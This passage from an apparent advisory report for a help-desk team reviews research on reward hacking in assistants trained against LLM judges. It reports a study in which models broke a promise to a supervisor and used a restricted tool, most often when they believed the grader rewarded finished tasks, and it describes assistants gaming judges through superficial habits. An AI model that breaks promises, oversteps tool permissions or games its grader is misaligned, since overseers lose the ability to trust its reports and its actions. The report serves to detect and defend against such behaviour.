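The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a test of honesty in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both sets of documents cut the early version's promise-breaking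 well below its usual rate, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

These were unreleased versions with artificial beliefs, and the tasks were unlike customer support. But if an assistant behaves well because it expects a grader to reward it, the judge and an expert reading simulated sessions might both miss how it treats real customers. To find out, the help desk would need outcomes from live sessions, which is another reason to run a small pilot.

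### How gaming shows

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Gaming occurs when training increases the bias while true quality stays level or falls. The team can't observe these parts directly but can estimate them by having experts label new sessions at each stage of training, for example 200 chosen at random.

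| Stage of training | Judge passes | Experts pass | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 68% | 12 |
| Early | 87% | 72% | 15 |
| Middle | 93% | 72% | 21 |
| Late | 97% | 66% | 31 |

The experts' pass rate falls by 6 points between the middle and late stages, but with 200 labels at each stage, the margin of error on that change is about 9 points. The gap between the judge's and the experts' pass rates is clearer evidence. It grows by 19 points from start to finish, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 28 if the judge and the experts disagree on 22% of sessions at the start and 33% at the end. The team should track this gap as well as the experts' pass rate.

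Reading a few dozen sessions from each stage also helps, since a habit such as opening with "Okay" is obvious when it appears in most of them.

### Which defences work

Using a separate judge for the final evaluation is an easy defence that sometimes works. The judges that graded Baldo and colleagues' conversations had no part in the reward, and they detected the decline. The tricks that fooled the small Qwen judge were less effective against Claude Opus 4.5. Suh and colleagues also used separate judges, but those judges gave the assistant trained with the role-playing user a 55.4% win rate over the untrained one, while people gave it 50.6%. Those figures come from different tasks and their margins of error overlap, so they only weakly suggest that judges can share a mistake. A separate judge also stops being independent if the team keeps using it to decide which version to train further.

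New labels on the optimized assistant's replies are the strongest defence, because they don't rely on another model's scores. Labels from before the tuning can't replace them, since the replies have changed. The audit that caught a deliberately unhelpful assistant in *Causal Judge Evaluation* would also suit this purpose, if the team repeats it after each round of tuning.

Choosing a version by its human labels can also inflate its score. If the four stages in the table were equally good and the team released the one with the highest expert pass rate, that rate would be about 3 points too high on average because of sampling error. The team should label one more random sample from the version it chooses and report only that result.

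Limiting optimization helps if the team knows where to stop. Baldo and colleagues' assistant would have kept 0.30 points on MindEval if training had ended at its peak. Many training methods subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, but Gao and colleagues found that this worked like stopping early and gave no better quality at a given KL, though they warn that the result could depend on their settings. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward has heavy-tailed errors, a policy can have an enormous average reward and almost no KL divergence while being no better than the original. The team can choose a sensible limit only by checking the assistant against trusted labels during training.

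Updating the judge has had the most mixed results. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs showing the exploited habits to their reward model's 30,000 original examples and retrained the assistant. Its MindEval score still rose and then fell, and most of the habits were new. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* similarly found that a reward for suitable length led to other exploits. An updated judge can also overfit its examples. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* agreed with people on 80% of the small set used to tune it but only 51.9% of the full set.

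Continuous updates worked better. In Baldo and colleagues' own method, a language model reads a sample of replies every five training steps and describes any bad habit that the reward model seems to reward. A second model then checks every new reply for the listed habits and lowers the reward for each one it finds. The assistant ended at 3.84 on MindEval, compared with 3.39 without the penalties. The model that wrote the penalties also gave the MindEval grades, but scores from the two other judges showed gains at least as large. The method can only penalize a habit after it has appeared, and the meaning of a given reward changes during training. A help desk that used the method would have to regrade sessions from every stage with one fixed judge before comparing them.
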